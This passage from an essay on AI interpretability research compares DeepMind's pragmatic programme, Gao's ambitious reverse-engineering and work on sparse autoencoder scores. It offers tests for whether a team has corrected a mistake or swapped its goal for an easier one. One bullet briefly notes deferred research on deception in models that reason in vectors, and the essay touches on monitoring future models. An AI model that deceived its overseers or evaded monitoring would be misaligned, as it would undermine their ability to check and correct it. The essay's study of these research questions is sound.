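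The ambitious approach is still far from its goal. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that its methods do poorly on strict measures and that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes intractable. They also list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

### Applying the tests

The table applies some of the earlier questions to all three kinds of work.

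| Question | Improving autoencoder scores | Pragmatic work | Ambitious work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the stated goal change? | No | Yes, if it was reverse-engineering; no, if it was safe AGI | No |
| What would success change? | Unclear | How developers test or monitor the next model | Which larger model to try to understand next |
| How does a simple or crude alternative score? | Nearly as well | The team tries simple methods first | On the strictest measures, every method scores zero |
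| What simplification remains? | Scores stand in for finding the true concepts | Present models stand in for more capable ones | Small, specially trained models stand in for ordinary ones |
| How much transfers to future systems? | Unknown, but it helped little on several present tasks | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest warning sign is in the first column. Nanda and colleagues later admitted that they hadn't known how small the reconstruction error needed to be, or what they could learn from a smaller one about an autoencoder's uses. A funder could have asked about this in early 2024 without running an experiment. But a funder who insisted on a good answer would also have stopped the project on the assistant character, so a bad answer is a better reason to set a review date than to cancel a grant.

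The older programme looks more like Campbell's law than tractability substitution, because researchers kept the same problem but judged their progress by a poor measure. If Campbell's law were the whole explanation, they should have returned to reverse-engineering once they abandoned the measure, but DeepMind's team mostly moved to other problems. The team abandoned the measure while also learning that autoencoders did badly on useful tasks, so either could have caused the move. We would need to check the autoencoder papers' promises separately to find out whether researchers had also exaggerated.

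For the newer programme, the answer depends on how the goal is stated. A funder who paid for reverse-engineering can see that DeepMind has openly stopped pursuing it as its main aim, while one who paid for safe AGI has been told that the goal is the same and the new route is better. Effort moved partly because other problems were yielding results: Nanda and colleagues cite disappointing progress on the old aim and call the new work more tractable. Whether this is substitution depends on whether the new work contributes as much to safe AGI as they say.

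### Correction or substitution?

Several observations could help tell whether DeepMind corrected a mistake or replaced its target with something easier:

- **Does the team return to hard problems when they become easier to study?** There are signs that it does. Nanda took up the Jacobian lens after Anthropic developed it. In December 2025 the team had also put off studying deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, because it didn't know what such models would look like. One of Nanda's later posts concerns how to interpret DiffusionGemma, a DeepMind model that passes vectors as well as words between its steps.
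- **Does it abandon proxies that stop tracking the goal?** The team says it will. A funder could ask for a dated list of the proxy tasks it has dropped, with reasons.
- **Do its methods keep working?** Researchers could repeat the procedure used on Sonnet 4.5, unchanged, on several later models.
- **Would a company have paid for the work anyway?** Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that DeepMind's wider safety team now focuses more on getting its methods into production. This can reduce risk now, but it may also favour problems that matter to current products. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google.

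The first observation is a weaker version of the landslide programme's quarry test, because new models and tools also offer quick discoveries. Nanda and colleagues recommend new topics partly for that reason, so a team that wanted only results might have made the same choices.

Gao's programme needs a similar check. His group has kept its original target, but for now it studies small models built to be understandable, while DeepMind studies realistic models and accepts partial understanding. Gao hopes to produce an understandable version of GPT-1, an early language model, and use what he learns to do the same for GPT-2. A funder can check whether his group takes those steps, and whether the circuits it finds also explain models that weren't built to be understandable.

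The tests worked best on reconstruction scores, because researchers could compare the scores with a practical task and with partly random autoencoders. They did much less to settle the dispute between Gao and Nanda, which is about how well today's methods will work on models that don't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues found it hard to tell even whether too many people were already working on reverse-engineering.
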